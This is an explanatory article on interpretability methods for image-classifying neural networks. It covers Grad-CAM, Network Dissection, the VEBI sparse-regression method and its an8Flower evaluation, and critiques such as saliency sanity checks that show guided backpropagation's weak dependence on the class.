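# Explanation feedback for image classifiers: using a network's internal units to justify a single prediction

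## Showing what a network has learned and explaining one of its decisions

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as "tiger cat" or "ski resort". Most classifiers since 2012 have been neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers rather than written rules. Training adjusts those numbers on a large set of labelled pictures until the network produces the right labels. ImageNet, the best-known set, has 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes. The trained network contains no explanation of why a given picture gets its label.

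One branch of interpretability research studies a network's internal units, the parts whose responses to a picture researchers can read one at a time. A catalogue of what each unit responds to is informative, but it doesn't explain why the network labelled a particular photograph "cat". In *FICNN*, a survey of interpretation methods, Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023) therefore distinguish interpretation feedback from explanation feedback. Interpretation feedback consists of pictures or numbers that show what units have learned, regardless of what the network predicts. Explanation feedback uses the units to justify the prediction for one image.

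### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture reaches the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional network processes the grid in layers of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero (a step known as ReLU). It repeats this at every position across the picture. The result at each position is the filter's activation there, which is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights, such as a dark diagonal edge. Together, the activations form an activation map, a coarse grid that shows where the filter responded and how strongly.

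Filters in the second layer do the same with the first layer's maps instead of pixels, so they respond to arrangements of edges, and each later layer works on the maps of the layer before it. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) picture each layer's output as a cube of numbers, with position in the image along two sides and the filter along the third. In the network they studied, early layers detected edges and later ones shapes and object parts. In VGG-16, a standard network of the 2010s, the cube for the last of the 13 convolutional layers holds about 100,000 activations for a single picture, from 512 filters with maps of 14 by 14 positions.

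From the last maps the network has to get to a label. In the simplest design it averages each map into one number and then computes a weighted sum for every class:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the average activation of unit $k$ on this picture, and $w_k^c$ is the weight from unit $k$ to class $c$. The sum $S_c$ is the class score, or logit. The network turns the scores into probabilities and labels the picture with the highest-scoring class. Training fixes the weights, so only the activations change from one picture to the next. The product $w_k^c a_k$ is the unit's contribution to the class on this picture, and in this design the contributions add up exactly to the score.

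In many networks, no single weight links a unit to a class. VGG-16, for example, has three more layers after its last feature maps, and each layer combines all the outputs of the layer before it.

### Grad-CAM: a heatmap for one class on one picture

In the simple design, the class score is a sum over units and positions, which can be taken in either order. Summing over the units first gives a total for each position, and these totals form a heatmap of how much each part of the picture adds to the class score. An earlier method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), produced heatmaps this way, but only for networks with the simple design.

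Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM* (2017), extended the idea to convolutional networks in general by putting a gradient where the missing weight would be. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score rises when that activation rises slightly. One backward pass through the network yields it for every activation at once. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score $y^c$ for the chosen class and averages it over all positions $(i,j)$ of each map $A^k$ to get one weight per unit:

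$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The last step keeps only the locations that count as evidence for the class. For VGG-16, the result is a 14 by 14 grid of values, which software enlarges and overlays on the photograph. In a network with the simple design, $\alpha_k^c$ equals the output weight $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor that doesn't change the picture, so Grad-CAM reproduces CAM.

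The map depends on which class is chosen. In a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. Guided Backpropagation, an older technique that marks individual pixels, gave nearly the same picture for both classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness, meaning how closely the heatmap matches what the network computed. They masked patches of the input one at a time, recorded how the class score changed, and correlated those changes with the heatmap over 2,510 photographs. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.254, higher than CAM's 0.208 and Guided Backpropagation's 0.168 but still weak, since perfect agreement would be 1.

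An imprecise heatmap can still help reveal bias in the training data. The same team trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, but it was only 82% accurate on new pictures. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

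A Grad-CAM map sums over all units, so it doesn't show what each one contributed. Heat on a cat's head may come from a unit for ears, one for whiskers, one for eye colour or all of them together. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* that such maps show *where* the important features are but not *what* they are. Methods that examine units have the opposite problem.

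### Two definitions and two kinds of feedback

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas define two tasks, model interpretation and model explanation. The goal of model interpretation is to determine which features of the training data $D$ a network $F$ has encoded in its internal representations $R$. In practice, this means finding the relevant units, the ones critical to how the network functions, and showing what they respond to. Model explanation aims to justify why $F$ produced the output $f_i$ for a single input $x_i$. In practice, this means indicating which characteristics of the input contributed to the decision.

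Explanation feedback, as they use the term, combines interpretation, whose definition doesn't mention any single input, with explanation, whose definition doesn't mention internal representations. An interpretation method first picks out relevant units, and those units are then used to justify the prediction for a particular image. By this standard, ordinary Grad-CAM performs model explanation but gives no explanation feedback, because it starts from the whole layer rather than from units selected by an interpretation method.

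Papers use different terms for this distinction. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) make a slightly different one, between "interpretation" and "explanation". An interpretation translates an abstract concept, such as a class, into something a person can look at, and an explanation is the set of input features that contributed to a decision on one example. They deliberately left out the network's internal representations. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) distinguishes explaining a network's representation from explaining its processing, and compares this to the difference between a program's data structures and a trace of its execution.

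These two tasks are most often called "global" and "local" explanation. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses "global" for methods that find a typical case for an output and "local" for methods that identify which features of one example counted for or against the prediction. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines global interpretability to include every method that shows what hidden units have learned. Readers can usually take "global explanation" to mean interpretation and "local explanation" to mean explanation.

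The translation does not always hold, though, because "global" and "local" describe how many images an output covers, while the 2023 definitions depend on what the output explains. In *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, Rathore and Tadepalli (2025) build what they call global explanations by combining reasons for decisions on single images. These explanations are global in scope but still concern decisions. The opposite mismatch, which is more common and more harmful, occurs when a picture is local in the sense that it concerns only one image but has nothing to do with the prediction.

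### Five forms of interpretation feedback

Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas sort the pictures that interpretation methods produce into five forms.

- Synthetic images. An algorithm starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to drive a unit or a class score as high as possible. With only a simple penalty to hold pixel values down, the results are mostly grey with a few edges and patches of colour, as Montavon and colleagues describe them. Noise and unclear patterns leave room for viewers to find what they expected.
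- Image patches. The method cuts out the pieces of real photographs on which a unit responds most strongly.
- Exemplar images. These are whole photographs from the data set, and the viewer has to work out what they have in common.
- Average patches. The method lays many cut-outs for the same unit over one another and averages them. Where the unit responds to one consistent pattern the average stays recognisable, and where it responds to a mixture the average blurs.
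- Heatmaps. An overlay marks where in a picture a unit responds.

Patches are the most common form of output. Of the 33 methods in the survey's summary table, 16 produce patches, 7 synthetic images, 5 exemplars, 5 heatmaps, and 2 average patches. Some methods produce two forms, and three produce none. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas regret that so few methods produce average patches, because a handful of top-scoring patches can make a unit look more consistent than it is.

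Network Dissection is the clearest case of a method that labels units without regard to any prediction. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, first assembled a data set called Broden, in which people or programs had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. They ran every Broden picture through a trained network and recorded the activation maps. For each unit $k$ they set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed, enlarged the maps to the size of the pictures and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. They then compared that region with the marked region $L_c(x)$ for each concept $c$, by intersection over union, the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together:

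$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the data set. A unit gets the label of the concept with the highest value and counts as a detector if that value exceeds 0.04.

Although the 4% cut-off looks lax, one later result supports it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a unit in VGG-16 that overlapped with aeroplanes at only 9%, yet a simple threshold on its peak activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Human raters were also reasonably satisfied with the automatic labels, at least in later layers. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network, they accepted 71% of these labels as descriptive, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted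 37% and 82% respectively.

The procedure never uses a class score. It needs only the network's forward pass up to the layer being studied. In one experiment in *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and their co-authors replaced each of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with a random mixture of all 256 (mathematically, a rotation). The layers above can undo this rotation exactly, so the rotated network gives the same output as the original on every picture, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions even when the method finds very different concept detectors in them.

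### The verdict on 33 methods

The summary table in *FICNN* has a column for "explanation capability", which records whether a method can use what it finds to justify the prediction for a specific input. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas answer "Yes" for 2 of the 33 methods: VEBI, which chooses filters by sparse regression, and Critical Subnetworks, which keeps filters by learned gates. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning they work on a network that has already been trained. The answer is "No" for the other 20 post-hoc methods and for all 11 networks designed to be interpretable from the start. That "No" is open to dispute for ProtoPNet and its successors, which classify by comparing parts of the image with learned parts. The survey treats explanation as an optional capability that makes an interpretation method more valuable.

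Two is probably an undercount, even among the post-hoc methods. For Network Dissection, the table cites the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), which has a section on explaining single predictions. It uses the weighted sum described above. The researchers averaged each unit's map into a number $x_n$, trained a linear classifier on these numbers, and ranked the units for a given photograph by $w_n x_n$, the activation times the weight for the predicted class. They then showed the regions where the top units fired, along with the units' Broden labels. For a photograph classified as "gardening", the top units were detectors for person, arm, plate and potted plant. For "fishing", they were detectors for person, tree, river and water.

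The method also explained mistakes. The network labeled one gardening photograph "cutting vegetables", and one of the top units for that prediction was a table detector that had fired on the ground.

That counts as explanation feedback under any reasonable reading of the 2023 definition. The table's "No" is still defensible, because the ranking explains a linear classifier added afterwards rather than the network's own output, and the labelling procedure itself does not involve any prediction. The column is best read as a record of what each method's core procedure provided in 2023, not as a limit on how the units it finds can be used.

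### Three degrees of dependence

The disagreement over Network Dissection is easier to handle once the possible outputs are sorted by what they depend on.

Some feedback depends on neither the image being classified nor the prediction. For example, the strip of patches for a "floppy ear" unit is the same whether the network has just labelled an image a spaniel or a teapot.

Other feedback shows where a unit activates in the image being classified. Overlaying a floppy-ear unit's activation map on a photograph of a spaniel highlights the ears. The overlay changes with the photograph and looks very much like a Grad-CAM heatmap, but it would be the same whatever class the network predicted, because the map comes from a layer below the class scores and does not use them. This feedback is therefore local to the image but does not explain the decision. It shows that the network detected an ear,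 but not whether the ear counted for the label, against it, or not at all.

The remaining kind of feedback, and the only one that explains the decision, weights the unit's activation by its effect on the predicted class. Olah and colleagues estimate that effect by multiplying the activation by the gradient of the class score. They can then report both that the network detected a floppy ear and how much the ear supported "Labrador retriever".

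Changing the photograph or the class is a practical way to check what a visualization shows. If it stays the same when the photograph changes, it describes the unit in general. If it stays the same when only the class changes, it shows a location and not a reason for the prediction. Grad-CAM produces different maps for cat and dog in the same photograph, while Guided Backpropagation produces nearly identical images for the two classes.

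Evidence about how a network recognizes a class may not explain its decision on a single image. Bau and colleagues measured how units affect classes by ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero and seeing what changes. Their VGG-16 network sorted pictures into 365 kinds of scene. When they removed the four units that mattered most for "ski resort", which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Keeping only those 20 and removing the other 492 left ski-resort accuracy at 77.7%. These results are strong evidence that the network uses those units to recognize ski resorts, but they are averages over many pictures. The network may label a particular photograph of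 a ski lodge at night correctly because of the house unit alone, and we can't tell from the class-level figures whether it did.

Recent methods tend to combine all the parts of an explanation. For each concept, *ConEx* (2026) is designed to provide a representation inside the network, a map of where the concept appears in the image and a score for its contribution to the class.

### A worked example

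In this example, a network of the simple design, with two classes and four units in its last layer, classifies a photograph of a cat on a lawn. The numbers are invented.

| Unit | Activation | Cat weight | Contribution to cat | Dog weight | Contribution to dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Pointed ear | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Whiskers | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
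| Floppy ear | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Class score | | | 1.00 | | 0.55 |

The network scores cat at 1.00 and dog at 0.55. The grass unit is the most active of the four and would have the brightest overlay, but it adds 0.09 to the cat score and twice as much to the dog score. Without it, cat would lead by more, 0.91 to 0.37. Someone who looks only at activations will therefore mistake grass for the reason the network chose cat. Achtibat and colleagues report that in real networks, too, the examples that activate a unit most strongly are not always those on which the unit is useful to the prediction.

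The weights alone are also misleading. Whiskers has the largest weight for cat and floppy ear the largest for dog, but the photograph hardly activates the floppy-ear unit, so it adds only 0.10 to dog. In the simplest case, according to Montavon and colleagues, a feature is relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. When each unit's activation is multiplied by its weight, pointed ear contributes most to cat (0.56) and whiskers contributes most to dog (0.20). Ranking the units by activation, weight or contribution therefore puts a different unit first for "cat" each time.

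The whiskers unit contributes more to the dog score than any other unit does, but it adds even more to the cat score, so on balance it favours cat by 0.20. The difference between a unit's two contributions shows how much it explains the choice of cat over dog, and this difference is largest for pointed ear, at 0.49. Ablation supports this result, since setting the pointed-ear unit to zero changes the scores to 0.44 for cat and 0.48 for dog, which flips the label. Zeroing any other single unit in this example does not flip it.

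The arithmetic is this simple because the last step of the network is a weighted sum. Olah and colleagues considered attribution between adjacent layers well founded for this reason, but were more cautious about attribution between layers further apart, where many of the methods of the time had proved unreliable. For example, suppose a later layer adds up two units but caps the total at 1, and both units have activation 1. Raising either one slightly changes nothing, so both gradients are zero, and activation times gradient gives both units a contribution of zero. Ablating either one alone also changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

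One remedy is to look at sets of units or concepts instead of single ones. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds of set. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the model's output when all other concepts are kept. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the output when all others are erased. In the capped example, the two units together form the contrastive set, and either one alone is an abductive set.

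For the cat on the lawn, with units erased by setting them to zero, pointed ear is the only contrastive set. There are two abductive sets, pointed ear alone and whiskers alone. Whiskers alone give "cat" by 0.40 to 0.20, but restoring grass and floppy ear while pointed ear stays at zero changes the label to "dog".

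## VEBI: filters chosen by sparse regression

In the cat-on-the-lawn example, the weights came straight from the network's last layer. For filters further back, which have no such weights, Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars (2019), in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation*, estimate substitutes by regression. The *FICNN* survey calls their method VEBI. (José Oramas is an author of both papers.)

Before explaining any predictions, VEBI searches the whole network and selects a small set of filters for each class. When the network labels a new image, VEBI looks up the filters for that label, keeps the ones that matter most for that image and draws a heatmap for each.

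### Fitting weights to the labels

In the first stage, VEBI runs every training image through the network and reduces each filter's activation map to its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared activations). The norm is large if the filter responds strongly anywhere in the image, but it doesn't show where. Layers differ in their number of filters and the size of their activations, so VEBI divides each norm by the sum of the norms in its layer (L1 normalisation). For example, if a layer's norms are 6, 3 and 1, they become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. VEBI then joins the normalised values from all layers below the class scores into a vector $x_i$ for image $i$.

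The regression then looks for weights that predict the labels from these vectors. Let the columns of a matrix $X$ be the vectors of all the training images. Let $L$ be a matrix with one row per class and one column per image, holding 1 where the image belongs to the class and 0 elsewhere. VEBI solves

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \|X^\top W - L^\top\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w_j\|_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } j$$

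The objective is the sum of squared errors over all images and classes, as in ordinary least squares. Column $w_j$ of $W$ holds the weights for class $j$, one per filter. The constraint limits the sum of the absolute values of each class's weights to $\mu$. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. It sets most weights to exactly zero, because the total is limited and a filter gets weight only if that reduces the error more than giving the same weight to other filters would. The filters with nonzero weights are the relevant units for the class.

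Raising $\mu$ increases the number of selected filters. Oramas and colleagues found that the additional filters are more specialised and help with rare examples of a class. They set $\mu$ to 10 to keep the sets small.

A single run of VEBI covers all classes and needs only the training set's existing labels. Network Dissection needs pixel-by-pixel annotations, and most of the other class-specific post-hoc methods in Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas's survey have to be run separately for each class.

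VEBI's interpretation feedback consists of an average patch for each selected filter, made from the filter's 100 strongest responses. Unlike the heatmaps, these patches are the same for every photograph. On a subset of ImageNet with 13 kinds of cat, they showed the dark head of a Siamese, the nose and mouth of a cougar and the coats of jaguars and tigers. For a network trained to tell which of 12 cities a fashion photograph was taken in, they showed bare or covered legs, hair length and the colour of clothes.

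### From a prediction to a set of heatmaps

For a new image, the network predicts a class $\hat{j}$, and VEBI computes the response vector $x$ as before. It then multiplies the class's weights by the responses, element by element:

$$r = w_{\hat{j}} \circ x$$

Each entry of $r$ is one filter's contribution, as in the lawn example, except that the weight now comes from the regression. Suppose the three filters with entries 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have weights 0, 2 and −1 for the predicted class. Their contributions are 0, 0.6 and −0.1. VEBI picks the filters with the highest contributions, so a filter that counts against the predicted class, such as the third, gets no heatmap.

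The norms discarded all information about position, so VEBI still has to find where in the image each chosen filter responded. It does this by working backwards from the filter's activations to the pixels. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are two older techniques for this. Both resemble the backward pass that computes a gradient and differ from it only at the ReLU steps. At each ReLU, the backward pass receives a number $R$ from the layer above and sends a number $T$ to the layer below. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, put the rules in a common form. If $y$ is the ReLU's input during the forward pass, then

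$$T_{\text{gradient}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{deconv}} = \mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R \qquad T_{\text{guided}} = \mathbb{1}[y>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R>0]\,R$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The four possible cases, with invented numbers, look like this:

| Forward input $y$ | From above, $R$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
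| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VEBI uses guided backpropagation, which passes a gradient back through a unit only if the unit was active and the gradient is positive. The resulting images show clean outlines, while plain gradient images look like noise to most people.

Backward passes like these tend to leave a grid pattern on the picture. Oramas and colleagues traced the grid to stride, the number of positions a filter moves between applications. With filters 3 wide and a stride of 2, neighbouring placements overlap at every second position, so those positions receive two contributions in the backward pass while the ones in between receive one.

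Their correction runs the backward pass with a stride of 1 and enlarges its input to fit. For an input of width $A$, a filter of width $M$, a border of $O$ extra positions on each side and a stride of $S$, the forward pass produces an output of width

$$B = \frac{A + 2O - M}{S} + 1$$

With $A = 11$, $M = 3$ and no border, a stride of 2 gives 5 positions and a stride of 1 would give 9. In the backward pass, VEBI stretches the 5 values to 9 by copying each position's nearest neighbour and then applies the filter at every position, which removes the grid. However, the drawing no longer follows the network's computation exactly, because the backward pass uses the filter at positions that the forward pass skipped.

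Oramas and colleagues compared the corrected drawings with ordinary guided backpropagation in an occlusion test. They covered each picture with patches until they had hidden the 30% that the heatmap rated most relevant, and tracked the network's performance. On average, the network's prediction confidence differed by 2% between the two kinds of drawing. The correction seems to have made the drawings cleaner without moving the heat to less relevant places, but such a small difference doesn't show whether either drawing marks the right pixels.

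The user gets a label and a few heatmaps, each marked with the number of the layer it came from. Some of the filters chosen for handwritten digits respond to blank space. When the digit is a 2, Oramas and colleagues interpret this response as evidence that it is not a 0.

### Association with the label and use by the network

The regression uses filter responses to predict the true labels rather than the network's class scores, so a large weight means that a filter's response correlates with the class, given the other filters in the fit. The network may not use that filter to classify the image. If most of the dogs in a training set stand on lawns, a grass filter helps to predict "dog" and may get a large weight, even if the later layers don't use it. The lasso is also known to choose arbitrarily between near-duplicates. If two filters respond almost identically to whiskers, it tends to keep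 one and drop the other, and it may drop the one that the later layers use.

A thought experiment shows how wide the gap could be. Replacing the weights of the network's last layer with random numbers would make its predictions nonsense. But the filters below would respond exactly as before and the true labels wouldn't change, so the regression weights would stay the same. If the damaged network then labelled a spaniel "teapot", VEBI would present the teapot filters that respond most to the spaniel as the reason.

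The main evidence that this gap is small in practice comes from ablation. Oramas and colleagues set the selected filters to zero and measured the drop in classification accuracy on four data sets: handwritten digits, the fashion photographs, the full ImageNet and its cat subset. Depending on the data set, the regression had selected 46, 92, 104 or 248 filters from all layers and, in the same order, 28, 101, 111 or 180 when restricted to convolutional layers. Removing the selected filters reduced accuracy more than removing random filters from the same layers. The drop was larger for filters selected from all layers than for those selected only from convolutional layers, even on the two data sets where the all-layer selection contained fewer filters. Methods limited to convolutional layers therefore probably miss part of what the network relies on.

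Removing the selected filters did more harm than removing random ones, so as a group they have a causal effect on the network's performance. If the regression had found only patterns that the network ignores, removing them should have done no more harm than removing random filters.

The experiment doesn't connect any one filter to the class it was supposed to explain, because Oramas and colleagues removed the filters of all classes together and averaged accuracy over all classes. The ski-resort ablations measured the effect on a single class. The random control is also weak, because the regression tends to select filters whose responses are large and vary with the class. Removing a very active filter disturbs the later layers more than removing a less active one, whatever the two detect. Random filters with similar activity would have made a fairer comparison.

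A more direct test of VEBI as an explanation method would be to zero only the filters it displays for one image and check whether the predicted class's score falls.

Oramas and colleagues also measured how well the selected filters alone predict the labels, and found that a small $\mu$ is enough for good predictions. This shows that the regression fits its target, which is the labels rather than the network's output.

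### an8Flower: images with a known answer

Ablation tests the choice of filters but not the heatmaps. In ordinary photographs, nobody can be sure which pixels a heatmap should mark, so Oramas and colleagues built a synthetic data set, an8Flower, in which they decided what distinguishes the classes. They rendered a 3D model of a plant from 40 angles, then cropped and rotated the pictures to produce 1,000 images per class.

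In the six-class version, the classes differ only in the colour of the flower. A twelve-class version adds six classes in which the stem is coloured instead, so a network has to recognise both the colour and which part has it. A third version has two classes, which differ by balls on the flower or thorns on the stem. Each image comes with a mask over the region that defines its class.

To score a heatmap, they keep the pixels above a threshold, compute the IoU of those pixels with the mask, and repeat this for a range of thresholds. The score is the area under the curve of IoU against threshold, as a percentage. A heatmap identical to the mask would score 100. *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Models Visually* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2019), a two-page summary of the work, gives the averages over five train-and-test splits. In the table below, Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap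 by the guided-backpropagation picture, pixel by pixel. Grad-CAM++ is a later variant of Grad-CAM.

| Heatmap | VEBI's filters | Six classes | Twelve classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged activation maps | Yes | 16.8 ± 2.63 | 16.1 ± 1.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | Yes | 21.3 ± 0.77 | 21.9 ± 0.72 |
| Guided backpropagation with stride correction (VEBI) | Yes | 22.5 ± 0.82 | 23.2 ± 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 17.5 ± 0.25 | 14.8 ± 0.16 |
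| Guided Grad-CAM | No | 19.9 ± 0.61 | 19.4 ± 0.34 |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | 15.6 ± 0.57 | 14.6 ± 0.12 |
| Guided Grad-CAM++ | No | 19.6 ± 0.65 | 19.7 ± 0.27 |

VEBI has the highest score in both columns, but most of its advantage over Grad-CAM comes from drawing sharp edges. The first three rows use the same filters and differ only in how they draw them, so comparing them roughly separates the effect of drawing from that of filter selection. Switching from coarse maps to guided backpropagation adds 2.4 to 5.8 points, with or without VEBI's filters. The stride correction adds a little over 1 point, about the size of the spread between splits. Filter selection has a smaller effect than drawing. With coarse maps, VEBI's filters score 0.7 points below Grad-CAM on six classes and 1.3 above it on twelve. With guided backpropagation, they score 1.4 and 2.5 points above Guided Grad-CAM.

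A different kind of mask can reverse the order. *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) compares heatmaps with masks on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, where guided backpropagation reached a mean IoU of 0.062 and Grad-CAM reached 0.161. On ImageNet-S, the two were almost level at 0.215 and 0.218. Guided backpropagation scored lower on CUB probably because its thin outlines fill little of a mask that covers a whole bird, while Grad-CAM's broad blobs fill much of it.

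*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) raises a more basic objection to scoring explanations by overlap. It argues that IoU can't measure the quality of an explanation method at all, because if a network relies on the background, a faithful heatmap will mark the background and get a low score. an8Flower mostly avoids this problem, because a network can only be accurate on it by using the masked region. But a network can distinguish a red flower from a blue one using a single petal, and a heatmap that correctly marked only that petal would lose points for leaving out the rest of the flower.

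### Why guided backpropagation barely depends on the class

In 2018, Nie and colleagues criticized guided backpropagation, the drawing technique responsible for most of VEBI's lead. They took 10,000 ImageNet pictures, drew each one for two randomly chosen classes of VGG-16 and measured the distance between the two drawings. The average distance was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. In a second experiment, they slightly changed the pixels of a panda photograph so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of tall fur hat. The gradient drawing changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation drawing hardly changed.

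They also showed why. Take a network with one layer of $N$ small random filters $w_i$, followed directly by class scores, and let $V_{ik}$ be the weight from filter $i$ to class $k$. For a patch $y$ of the image, guided backpropagation draws

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(V_{ik},0)\;\mathbb{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i \;\approx\; \text{constant}\cdot \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

The condition $w_i \cdot y > 0$ keeps only the filters that point to the same side as the patch $y$. Their components perpendicular to $y$ cancel on average, and what remains points in the direction of $y$. The class affects the drawing only through $\max(V_{ik},0)$, which is never negative and has about the same average for every class. So the drawing reproduces the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. In the plain gradient, the weights $V_{ik}$ keep both signs and average to zero, leaving only noise.

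Surprisingly few filters are needed for the approximation. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Fully connected networks do far worse because each unit takes the whole image as input. One with 70,000 hidden units still gave a poorer picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters. Deconvolution recovers the image only in networks with max-pooling, which keeps the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Because pooling mostly keeps active units, it takes the place of the missing condition on $y$.

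The filters in a trained network aren't random, and the recovery is partial. For example, patches without edges activate few filters and drop out of the drawing. But this filtering is much the same for all classes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when a network loses what it has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output down to the input. Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed as the weights were replaced, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps did not, even when no trained weights remained. In another test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. The guided heatmap for a handwritten digit looked somewhat different, but it still marked most of the digit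 as positive evidence. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

"No change" slightly overstates the general result. In the experiments by Nie and colleagues, guided pictures from a random VGG-16 reproduced the photograph in full detail, while those from the trained network left out much of the background. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the picture, and randomising the fully connected layers made almost no difference. The technique responds to what early layers have learned but barely responds to the later layers, which turn features into a decision.

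In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found the same problem in more methods. They examined eight techniques that alter the backward pass, and the pictures from seven of them didn't depend on the parameters of later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative values influence each other as they propagate.

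Later work has softened the verdict somewhat. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of the randomisation test depends on the task. When networks classified pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed the modified test. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the recovery argument to a wider family of techniques and to weaker assumptions about the random weights. They conclude that such pictures show which input information the network uses, rather than how much each pixel counts. They say this explains why guided pictures change little when the weights are randomised, yet still do well when researchers cover the highlighted pixels. The 2018 test remains a standard check, and *Disentangling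 Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of network. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, still gives guided backpropagation as its example of a failure.

### The class-swap check

Oramas and colleagues knew of both 2018 papers and ran a check modelled on the one by Nie and colleagues. They kept the image fixed, asked VEBI to explain a class other than the predicted one, and compared the heatmaps. When they asked about "jaguar" for a cat that the network had labelled "tabby", the heatmaps changed to mark only features that the two animals share. They show example pictures from two ImageNet networks but don't measure how much the heatmaps differed.

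They reply to the criticism by arguing that VEBI uses guided backpropagation only to locate filters that the regression has already chosen for the class, so guided backpropagation doesn't have to explain the class itself. They add that VEBI's heatmaps highlight uniform areas when colour distinguishes a class, which an edge detector wouldn't do.

The first half of this reply is sound. VEBI's backward pass starts from a filter rather than a class score, so it doesn't matter much that guided pictures drawn from two class scores look alike. But starting from a filter also makes the class-swap check easy to pass. A different class has different regression weights, which select different filters, and different filters usually give different heatmaps. Because the network's class scores play no part in this, a network with a random last layer would also pass.

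The claim that the drawing locates the chosen filter is more doubtful for deep layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested this directly in *Salient deconvolutional networks* in 2016. They ran a photograph through AlexNet and stored the information that the backward pass needs from the ReLU and pooling steps. They then started the backward pass from the most active unit, from another unit at random and from a random mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, particularly in deeper layers. They concluded that the stored information determines the picture much more than the choice of unit does. Sixt and colleagues later started backward passes from random values at a chosen layer. For all the altered techniques except DeepLIFT, the results converged towards a single pattern as the pass moved towards the input.

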